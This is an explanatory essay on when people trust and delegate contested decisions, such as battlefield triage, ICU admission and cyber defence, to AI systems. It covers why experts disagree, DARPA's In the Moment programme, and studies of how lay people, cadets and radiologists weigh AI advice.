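# Trust and delegation to AI systems in decisions with no single right answer

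## When does a decision have no single right answer?

A contested decision is one on which competent, trusted experts disagree and for which no agreed standard marks one option as correct. Doctors, military commanders and disaster-relief workers all face such decisions. These decisions are hard to delegate to an artificial intelligence (AI) system because engineers normally train and grade such a system against a ground truth, an accepted correct answer to each case. Medical triage, deciding which casualties get treatment first, is a good example.

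Suppose a medic can treat only one of two casualties now. Casualty A has a 0.3 probability of surviving with treatment and none without it. Casualty B has a 0.9 probability with treatment and 0.6 without. If the medic treats A, the expected number of survivors is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If she treats B, it is 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. The two options are therefore tied under a rule of saving the most lives. A medic who puts the worst-off first treats A, who will die without her. A medic who gives priority to the patient more likely to survive if treated chooses B. The two medics can agree on the facts and the arithmetic and still make different decisions.

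Attitudes to risk also separate them. If the casualties live or die independently of each other, treating A leaves a 28% chance that both die and an 18% chance that both live. Treating B cuts the chance of losing both to 10%, but A is certain to die. The expected number of survivors is the same, but the risks are quite different. If a medic treats A and both patients die, the outcome does not show that she chose badly, because she knew there was a more than one in four chance of it.

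### Why experts disagree

Experts may give different answers because they lack facts, because they are inconsistent, or because they hold different values, including attitudes to risk. It matters a good deal which of these causes the disagreement.

When people disagree only because they lack facts, the decision still has a right answer, even if there is no time to find it. For example, two medics may both want to save the most lives, but one puts patient A's chance of surviving with treatment at 0.2 and the other at 0.4. The first treats B, expecting 0.9 survivors rather than 0.8. The second treats A, expecting 1.0 rather than 0.9. A scan or good records on similar injuries would show which medic is right.

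People are inconsistent when they make different choices given the same facts. For example, a medic might choose A on Monday and B at the end of a night shift on Thursday. If her colleagues are also inconsistent, the group will look divided even though they agree on principles. Asking each medic several times and taking their most common answer removes most of the inconsistency. Inconsistency is probably most common when the options are close, which makes it easy to mistake for a disagreement about values.

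Only differing values leave no right answer even in principle. The medic who favours the worst-off and the medic who favours the surest survivor will still disagree when both are rested and both know everything that anyone could know. There is one condition, which is that nobody has settled the ranking for them. A hospital that writes "worst-off first" into its protocol has supplied an answer for its own staff, though it has not thereby shown that the other medic was wrong. (Some philosophers hold that one ranking of values is correct whether or not anybody agrees on it. That may be so, but nobody can grade an AI system against an answer that competent people cannot agree on.)

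In practice, these causes occur together. *Burying our mistakes*, which deals with patients who have severe brain injuries, reports that one of the strongest predictors of a doctor withholding or withdrawing treatment is the doctor's expectation of severe disability. Research suggests that doctors' forecasts tend to be too pessimistic. But doctors also disagree about what makes a life worth living, and better data on recovery would not resolve that disagreement.

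### How far clinicians disagree

Doctors and nurses can disagree widely about how much treatment the same patient should receive. Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995), in *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw life support*, surveyed 1,361 doctors and nurses from intensive care units at 37 Canadian hospitals. Each chose a level of care, from comfort measures up to full intensive treatment, for patients in twelve written scenarios. More than half of the respondents picked the same level in only one scenario, and in eight, more than 10% chose opposite extremes. But the respondents largely agreed on which considerations mattered most, such as the patient's chance of surviving the current episode, mental function before the illness, and age. This is roughly what one would expect if people weigh the same considerations differently, and Cook and colleagues suggest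 that the values of individual staff explain part of the variation.

The spread is unlikely to come from unsure respondents guessing. *Confidence in life-support decisions in the intensive care unit* (1998), a second paper from the same survey, found considerable variation even among the answers given with the highest confidence. Senior doctors were more confident than nurses and junior doctors, but according to the paper, consistency may not increase with confidence.

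More recent surveys look much the same. Chacko, Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *The ICUPASS Study*, asked intensive care staff in the English West Midlands how likely they would be to admit each of ten invented patients, on a ten-point scale. A separate panel of eight consultants had sorted the cases beforehand into clear admissions, clear refusals and ambiguous ones. Among the 47 senior doctors, the middle half of the ratings covered 1 point on one clear refusal and 5.5 points on one of the ambiguous cases. It covered 6 points on a case that the panel had called a clear admission, so "clear" was evidently the panel's view and not everybody's. (Chacko and colleagues themselves stress a spread of 6 points across all answers to all cases. That number mixes differences between patients with differences between staff, and the figures for single cases are better evidence.)

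This does not by itself show that the senior doctors hold different values. Chacko and colleagues think that experience shapes how each doctor weighs risk against benefit, so a patient's chance of a bed may depend on who is on call. That is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's tolerance for risk. Each person rated each patient only once under normal conditions, so the survey cannot distinguish lasting differences in outlook from inconsistency. The most common reason for refusing a patient was futility, which the survey defined as a judgement that admission would not alter the outcome. That judgement is also a forecast, and some of these forecasts were presumably wrong.

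A Brazilian survey comes a little closer to separating facts from values. In *Discrepancies in intensive care unit triage decisions for patients with advanced cancer* (Dias da Silva and Araújo, 2026), 111 physicians assigned ten patients to priority levels and predicted their survival. Agreement on priority was low, with a kappa of 0.215 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The specialties disagreed most about patients near the end of life. For a patient with advanced dementia, 40.3% of intensive care doctors called admission inappropriate, compared with 11.1% of cancer and blood specialists. The two groups' predictions of one-year survival also differed, but the paper reports this for two other patients. The disagreement over the patient with dementia may therefore reflect different views of what intensive care is for, but the evidence is weak because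 the survey included only 21 cancer and blood specialists and had a response rate of about 26%.

The best example of disagreement that does not depend on medical facts comes from a question about ethics alone. *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment* asked physicians whether it is ethically acceptable to continue life-sustaining treatment when both the patient and the guardians want it to stop. In units that take adults as well as children, 92% disagreed that it is acceptable. In specialised children's units, 42% disagreed, 38% agreed and 16% were undecided. The question includes no prognosis that physicians could get wrong, so more knowledge about the patient could not resolve the disagreement among the children's doctors.

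Experts do agree on some questions in triage. In *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response*, 62 experts rated proposed statements over three rounds and reached consensus on 18 of the 24 that concerned triage. *A T2 Translational Science Modified Delphi Study* covered a harder subject, the treatment of trapped and mangled limbs where resources are scarce. Its 77 experts saw the panel's average rating after each round and could revise their own, but 21 of 44 statements still failed to reach consensus. Because an average doesn't explain the reasons behind the ratings, this is a weak test of whether the experts could have persuaded one another. It does show that knowing colleagues' average rating is often not enough to bring experts to consensus.

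This makes ground truth hard to establish. One could grade a system against the choice most experts make, but a majority shows only what most people would do, and eleven of the twelve Canadian scenarios had no majority choice.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

If people cannot judge a system by whether its answers are right, they need some other basis for trusting it. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another's decision, and researchers usually measure it by asking people for ratings. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make trust warranted, whether or not anyone feels it. People can therefore trust a fraud who lacks those properties. Reliance means acting on advice while keeping the final decision. Delegation means handing over the decision itself to a person or system.

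Trust and delegation often go together, but either can occur without the other. A medic with two casualties and a triage system she trusts may well decide for herself, because she has the time and will have to explain the result to her commander. If she has forty casualties and a system she thinks is poor, she may let it sort half of them anyway, because otherwise nobody will look at those people for an hour.

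Delegation also comes in degrees, which engineers describe by a person's place in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system proposes each decision and a person approves it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With the human off the loop, the system decides and acts without a person approving each decision. Brian Hermann, who manages cyber programmes at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, described a gradual move between these arrangements in MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine Defense Work*. At first, people would review and approve each defensive rule that an AI system wrote. Once operators felt comfortable, some rules would take effect immediately. Hermann was describing routine work, where people can at least check afterwards whether the rule stopped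 the attack.

### The In the Moment programme

The largest question is whether AI should make contested decisions without human oversight. In the Moment, a research programme that the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced in March 2022, directly addresses this question. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) calls a decision difficult when it has no right answer, trusted decision-makers disagree, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values make the choice hard.

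That definition combines causes of disagreement that the two-casualty case keeps separate. Uncertainty and time pressure can divide experts over a question that has a right answer, while conflicting values can divide them over one that doesn't. According to the same announcement, the programme took inspiration from medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in different places and researchers compare an algorithm's line with the spread of the experts' lines. The organ has a real edge, and the radiologists disagree because they lack facts about where it is. The medics who disagree about A and B have the facts they need. Researchers can still compare an algorithm's choice with the spread of the medics' choices, but doing so can't bring anyone nearer to a hidden correct answer.

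DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), says that difficult domains need "a different basis for trust". It proposes basing trust on human attributes, which are tendencies, such as risk aversion, that shape how a person chooses and that engineers could build into an algorithm. It borrows its general account of trust from the organisational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and F. David Schoorman, but narrows it to a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. It also rules out approaches that need a human in or on the loop. A year later, however, the programme manager, Matt Turek, expected the work to support systems that people could override as well as fully automatic ones.

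DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025) hypothesizes that people will be more willing to trust AI with decisions that have no single right answer if engineers can align the algorithms to them individually. It treats delegation as the expression of trust, which is convenient for an experiment because researchers can count delegations. The counts need some care in interpretation, because people like the medic with forty casualties also delegate when they are overloaded or have nobody better to ask.

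DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names the teams and divides the work between them:

- Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology work out how to identify and measure the attributes that shape a person's decisions. The Raytheon team planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about hard trade-offs and build experiments from their answers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*.
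- Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the algorithms that are supposed to decide as a given person would. Parallax's partners include Drexel University, whose researchers work on reasoning from past cases, which Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* likens to a lawyer's use of precedent.
- CACI International designs and runs the evaluation.
- The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy, law and ethics.

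Keeping the evaluation separate was deliberate. DARPA barred the evaluator from also holding an award to measure attributes or build algorithms.

The original plan had two phases, both medical. In the first, lasting 24 months, the teams would study triage in small military units and match algorithms to a group of trusted experts. In the second, lasting 18 months, they would study mass-casualty events and match an algorithm to one individual. The call for proposals describes what each phase might lead to. Soldiers with little medical training could carry a system modelled on a chosen group of experienced triage officers, and the commander of a field hospital could have one tuned to her own judgement. She would probably have to answer for that system's decisions.

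Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work beyond medicine to cyber security. It also reports higher trust ratings for aligned systems in the first phase. DARPA confirmed in September 2025 that it had "just added" cyber defence, where decisions can also lack a single right answer. A defender who suspects an intruder can cut a server off, which protects the data but takes the service away from everyone who needs it, and two good defenders may weigh those losses differently. Letting AI make such choices alone would go well beyond what at least one US command allows today. In October 2026 the head of Army Cyber Command, quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), said that all the work of its AI agents still had a human in the loop, and that his staff were deciding week by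 week what the agents could do alone.

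## Do people accept AI advice on matters of judgement?

People often accept advice from an AI system, and sometimes rely on it more than on the same advice from a person. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as estimating a stranger's weight or predicting next week's music chart. The findings on moral choices conflict. Many people object to machines making such choices, yet in recent experiments people handed their own moral choices to an AI more often than to another person.

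### How researchers measure advice-taking

Experiments on numerical advice mostly use what psychologists call a judge-advisor design. The participant, who is the judge, makes an estimate, receives another estimate as advice, and then makes a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moved towards the advice as a fraction of how far she could have moved:

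weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45. She has moved 5 out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 5/20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Researchers usually reset scores to 0 when people move away from the advice and to 1 when they overshoot it. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the measure can't show how people judge an adviser who agrees with them, which matters for contested decisions.

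When a question has a right answer, accuracy provides a benchmark for how much weight to give advice. Averaging your own estimate with that of a randomly chosen peer, which gives the peer's estimate a weight of 0.5, generally improves accuracy because the two errors partly cancel out. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that people usually move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice and lose accuracy as a result. Contested decisions have no such benchmark, so if a medic gives little weight to a colleague's view of which casualty to treat, nobody can work out how much accuracy she lost.

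The formula also needs a numerical scale. A medic who must treat either A or B cannot move a quarter of the way from A to B, so for such choices researchers count how often people switch to the adviser's option. They have to leave out people who agreed with the adviser from the start. If 100 medics consult a system, 70 already agree with it and 6 of the other 30 switch, the switching rate is 20%, not 6%. Switching is still a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish a medic who goes from certain to badly torn but keeps her choice from one who never read the advice.

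### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted the percentile real business students had reached in their class. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, another saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

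The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own. In the group that saw both, the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform them. Their confidence in the model also dropped, from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

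Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task on which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. (In the smaller of the two studies using this task, the effect was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win. It was significant in the larger one.)

Algorithm aversion is a narrower finding than its name suggests. People were put off a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. Those who had not seen it perform were more confident in its forecasts than in human ones, and Logg and colleagues point out that they also chose it more often.

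Logg and colleagues instead tested whether people treat the same advice differently when they think it comes from an algorithm. They showed 202 people a photograph of a man and asked them to guess his weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off his actual weight. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from previous participants. Both descriptions were accurate, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. It was 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for the people when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 when 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a potential date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the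 researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in Logg and colleagues' studies did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they took its advice, whereas participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies often did. The studies also differed in whose judgement the algorithm was compared with. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between it and their own estimate, rather than a stranger's. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore probably just people thinking highly of their own judgement.

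Experts are likely to rely less on AI advice than lay people do. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Medics and commanders presumably resemble these professionals more than they resemble online participants estimating a stranger's weight.

People seem more willing to use an algorithm when they have some control over the result. In three follow-up studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. They don't have that option when a system acts without human involvement.

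### Cadets and the public

Army cadets are closer to the people who might one day delegate decisions in the field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had at most ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

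Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues call this automation bias, meaning too much reliance on a machine. They also analysed only the rounds when the AI was wrong, adjusting for differences such as practice scores and attitudes to AI, and estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the bad advice, compared with 18.2% for the public.

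Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. These figures are probably misleading. The paper describes the trials as cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 trials it counts for cadets almost exactly match the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets times five rounds times 44% is about 519). If the count includes all of those rounds, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the correct answer.

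The same problem does not explain why the cadets were harder to mislead. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably had more correct answers to abandon. It is much less clear that their training was the reason. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became far more familiar in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are still comparable but acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

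The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Giving weight to testing makes sense when the question is whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, because tests can show how often an adviser is right. It is not obvious what "well-tested" would mean when the advice is about which of two casualties to treat.

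### Subjective and moral decisions

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people took algorithmic advice when predicting romantic attraction. These predictions have right answers, even though they seem subjective. Whether a woman would enjoy dinner with a particular man is a fact about her, though it may be hard to find out. The experiments therefore show that people take algorithmic advice about other people's tastes, but not whether they take it about what to value.

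People seem warier of algorithms when a task calls for personal judgement. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more reluctance to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones. Earlier studies reviewed by Logg and colleagues found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. That may be reasonable, since a friend knows what you like. These cases resemble contested decisions in that good advice depends on who is asking. But people soon find out if a film recommendation was bad, and they may not with a contested decision.

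People seem more resistant to AI in moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018) studied dilemmas in driving, law, medicine and war, and found that people disliked machines making the decision, even when it turned out well. They explain this by people's belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People disliked it less when a human stayed involved in the decision. However, most studies of this kind ask people to judge a hypothetical case in which they have no decision of their own to make.

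In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between directing $5 to a charity that would provide a mosquito net for one child and $7 to a charity that would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both protect young children from life-threatening conditions, and the experimenters paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. The researchers told them nothing about how the delegate would decide.

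In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human. Candrian and Scherer (2022) also found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human.

However, a large majority kept the decision for themselves in both experiments. The human delegate was a stranger with no special expertise, so the result doesn't show that people would choose an AI over an experienced medic. People may also delegate to be rid of a decision rather than because they trust whoever takes it. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy.

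Hüholt and Szech think that the wish to shed responsibility explains much of the AI's appeal. To test this, they made the donation hypothetical for some participants in the second experiment. Delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a human was lower (15.9% compared with 20.7%). People who could delegate to an AI also rated AI as more capable of such decisions when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.63). The ratings did not change when the delegate was human. Because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random, prior opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the difference. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into a higher opinion of the AI to justify handing over an uncomfortable decision.

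The effect on ratings is small, and the reasons people gave fit this account less well. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned responsibility. Among those who delegated to a human, the figures were about 4% and 44%, though there were only about 27 such people. People may be unaware of their motives or reluctant to admit them. If Hüholt and Szech are right, wanting to delegate can lead people to give a high trust rating, rather than the other way round. That would be a problem for any research programme, including In the Moment, that treats delegation as an expression of trust.

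The person's role may explain why these experiments differ from the studies of moral aversion. A bystander doesn't have the burden of making the decision, and someone who will be affected by it has good reason to care who makes it. Hüholt and Szech mention earlier research in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but preferred not to ride in one. In another study, which described an imaginary layoff, the people affected favoured a human decision-maker. A commander might therefore be happy to delegate triage to a system that her casualties would object to.

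Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion from Castelo and colleagues that people favour algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This fits the donation experiment but not the weight-guessing task, where participants preferred algorithmic advice even though nobody else had anything at stake.

A large survey also suggests that subjectivity is not the only thing that puts people off AI advice. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 30,994 people in 35 countries gave in 2023. On average across countries, 75.7% would use an AI companion, 60.6% would talk through a mental health problem with an AI, 49.8% would let one teach their child, and 45.3% would accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor. If subjectivity were what put people off, more of them should have accepted the diagnosis than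 the mental health conversation, because a diagnosis is more often simply right or wrong. The stakes probably matter more, since the survey asked about a "minor" mental health challenge and a companion to help with "day-to-day tasks", neither of which sounds very dangerous.

Willingness to accept an AI doctor also varied by country, from 25.6% to 71.3%, so people probably don't share a single attitude to AI advice. These figures reflect what people said they would do, and the donation experiment shows that hypothetical and real choices can differ.

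### Judging an adviser without outcomes

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments lost confidence in the model because they could compare its forecasts with the actual outcomes. Advice on a contested decision can't be checked this way, so a medic can't learn from experience how often an adviser is right about whether to put the worst-off first, and has to judge the adviser in some other way.

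The medic's most obvious clue to an adviser's quality is how often the adviser agrees with her own choices. This is a reasonable clue when there is a right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the medic is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with her in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, while one who guesses at random will agree in only 50%. As long as she does better than chance, she can therefore roughly estimate the adviser's accuracy without seeing the answers.

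When a decision is contested, a medic who puts the worst-off patients first will agree more often with an adviser who does the same than with one who favours the patients most likely to survive. She can learn from this whose priorities resemble hers. She can conclude that the adviser she agrees with more is better only if a good adviser is one who shares her priorities. She also can't tell from a single disagreement whether the adviser has different priorities or has estimated the chances of survival differently.

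How much people use this clue is less certain. Logg and colleagues examined whether people give more weight to advice that is close to their first guess, and found no correlation between first guesses and the weight given to advice in the photograph task. This is a weak test, because guesses that are much too high and much too low are both far from the advice and could cancel out in a simple correlation. The task also had a right answer. Experiments that vary how closely an AI matches a person's own choices are better suited to the question.

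Psychologists who study risk have a broader theory of trust called salient value similarity. According to this theory, when people can't check an expert's work, they trust those who seem to share the values that matter in the situation. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) used it to explain how people judge the risks and benefits of technologies. Most people can't assess the safety of a nuclear power station, but they can form a view of whether those in charge care about the same things they do. People who think so tend to trust those in charge more, see greater benefits and worry less about the risks.

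"Salient" here means relevant to the decision at hand. The medic and her adviser may agree about honesty and patient privacy, but that doesn't help her choose between the worst-off casualty and the surest survivor. She may also be happy to take triage advice from someone whose politics she can't stand. The account concerns the values people think they share, and they may be wrong about this. An adviser who sounds like her might choose quite differently.

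This kind of trust differs from trust in someone's competence. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose account of trust DARPA borrowed, distinguish a person's ability to do the job from her benevolence and integrity, which concern her motives and principles. An AI system may not have motives in the ordinary sense, but its designers or users give it objectives, and people can ask whether they share those objectives.

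In the two-casualty case, trust in competence means believing the system's estimates of each casualty's chances. Researchers can check these against the records of similar patients. Trust in motives means believing that the system will rank the outcomes acceptably, which researchers can't check against medical records. A medic could sensibly trust the estimates and still reject the recommendation.

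The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose the medic trusts a system because it puts the worst-off first, as she does, but it badly overestimates how well treatment works for casualties like A. If A's real chance with treatment is 0.05 rather than 0.3, then treating A saves an expected 0.65 lives, compared with 0.9 for treating B. The system chooses A. She might well have treated B if she had known, but because she agrees with the system's priorities, she may be slow to check its estimates.

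Some people may rely on their general view of machines instead of assessing the particular system. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy and found that those with more trust in automation were also more inclined to defer to AI, particularly in high-stakes scenarios such as criminal justice. This is only a correlation, in a sample recruited by word of mouth starting with computer science students, but it is a reason to interpret trust ratings cautiously in contested decisions. A high rating might mean that a person believes the system's forecasts, shares its priorities, likes technology in general or would rather not decide, and only some of these are good reasons to hand over the decision.

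## What do clinicians and patients do when the AI and the expert disagree?

Clinicians who see an AI system's advice usually move towards it, but often in the wrong cases or by the wrong amount, so even accurate advice may not improve their decisions. Patients may lose confidence in a doctor who recommends less testing than an AI does. Most of the evidence on clinicians concerns diagnosis, where researchers can grade answers against a reference, so it is a limited guide to decisions with no single right answer.

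### What the research covers

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals using AI advice. Thirty-six were about diagnosis and only three about triage or risk assessment. Two took place in real clinical settings, and in 12 the researchers controlled the advice. Of the 33 studies that measured performance, 31 used accuracy or a similar statistic that needs a correct answer. The other two used adherence to guidelines and a score from subject experts.

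Clinicians' attitudes to AI before they use a system help predict whether they will follow its advice. In two studies, those with negative attitudes were less likely to agree with its recommendations. In two others, they accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a person. One study found no effect. It is fairly clear that sceptics follow less advice, but none of these studies tested whether prior attitudes affect performance, so it is unclear whether sceptics make worse decisions.

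Wrong AI advice often lowered diagnostic performance. But clinicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and in two studies experts were harder to mislead than non-experts. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help. Of 13 studies that tested their effect on performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

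Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers try to build "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when trust is warranted, rather than increase trust overall. This is sensible, but in most of these studies trust counts as warranted when the advice matches the reference answer, so a contested decision would need some other test.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians. For example, a system's recommendation to treat casualty B might lead a medic to notice that B's blood pressure is falling, even if the medic rejects the recommendation. A study that judged usefulness by acceptance would count that advice as useless.

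### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how experts combine an AI's judgement with their own. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They then gave the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

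The AI was CheXpert, an academic model published in 2019 that was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use clinical histories. The main analysis covers two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the heart and middle of the chest.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists to assess every patient using the full history. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average probability estimate was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel, which the researchers acknowledge is not ground truth. The results held when they built the standard in other ways, including when they kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

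Judged against the panel's answers, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but it did not improve their average performance. Having the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%.

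The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. The predictions helped when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, but did harm when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but did harm when radiologists were already confident that there was no abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Bayes' rule tells a radiologist to multiply her own odds by the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, which is how many times more likely that prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then allows each part to have its own weight:

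log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

A radiologist who updates correctly gives full weight to both her own reading (d = 1) and the AI's prediction (b = 1). In the best-fitting version of the model, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's prediction about a quarter. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an abnormality at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two readings are independent, her odds should rise to 1, which is a probability of 50%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 30%.

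The AI made some decisions worse because of what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, which is treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same X-ray. Automation neglect can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves too little, but in the right direction, is still better off for having seen the prediction.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is evidence for the abnormality. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow and put the probability at 60%, and the AI usually gives about 80% when such a shadow is a real abnormality. The AI's 30% should therefore lower her estimate. If she forgets that she and the AI are both looking at the same shadow, she will raise it instead.

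In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring this overlap would lead a radiologist to adjust in the wrong direction. In these cases, the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where the model implies that the AI should help, the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, where radiologists would adjust in the right direction but might go too far, the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common the cases are, these changes nearly cancel out, leaving an average increase of about 0.002.

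Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For the lung abnormality, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, usually without the AI's help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, it would be best to send far more cases to a radiologist and the AI together. The paper leaves open whether any of this applies to generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions rather than just supply a probability.

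In contested decisions, too, a medic could easily count evidence twice, because the medic and a triage system may both estimate casualty A's chances of survival from the same pulse and wound. But a weight of b = 1 is correct only because both readings are evidence about the same fact. If the system recommends A because it puts the worst-off first, its preference is not evidence about whether A will survive, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far the medic should move towards it.

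The rule about who should read which X-ray has the same limit, because it depends on knowing how accurate the AI and the radiologists are at each level of the AI's confidence.

### Is it a bias to follow wrong advice?

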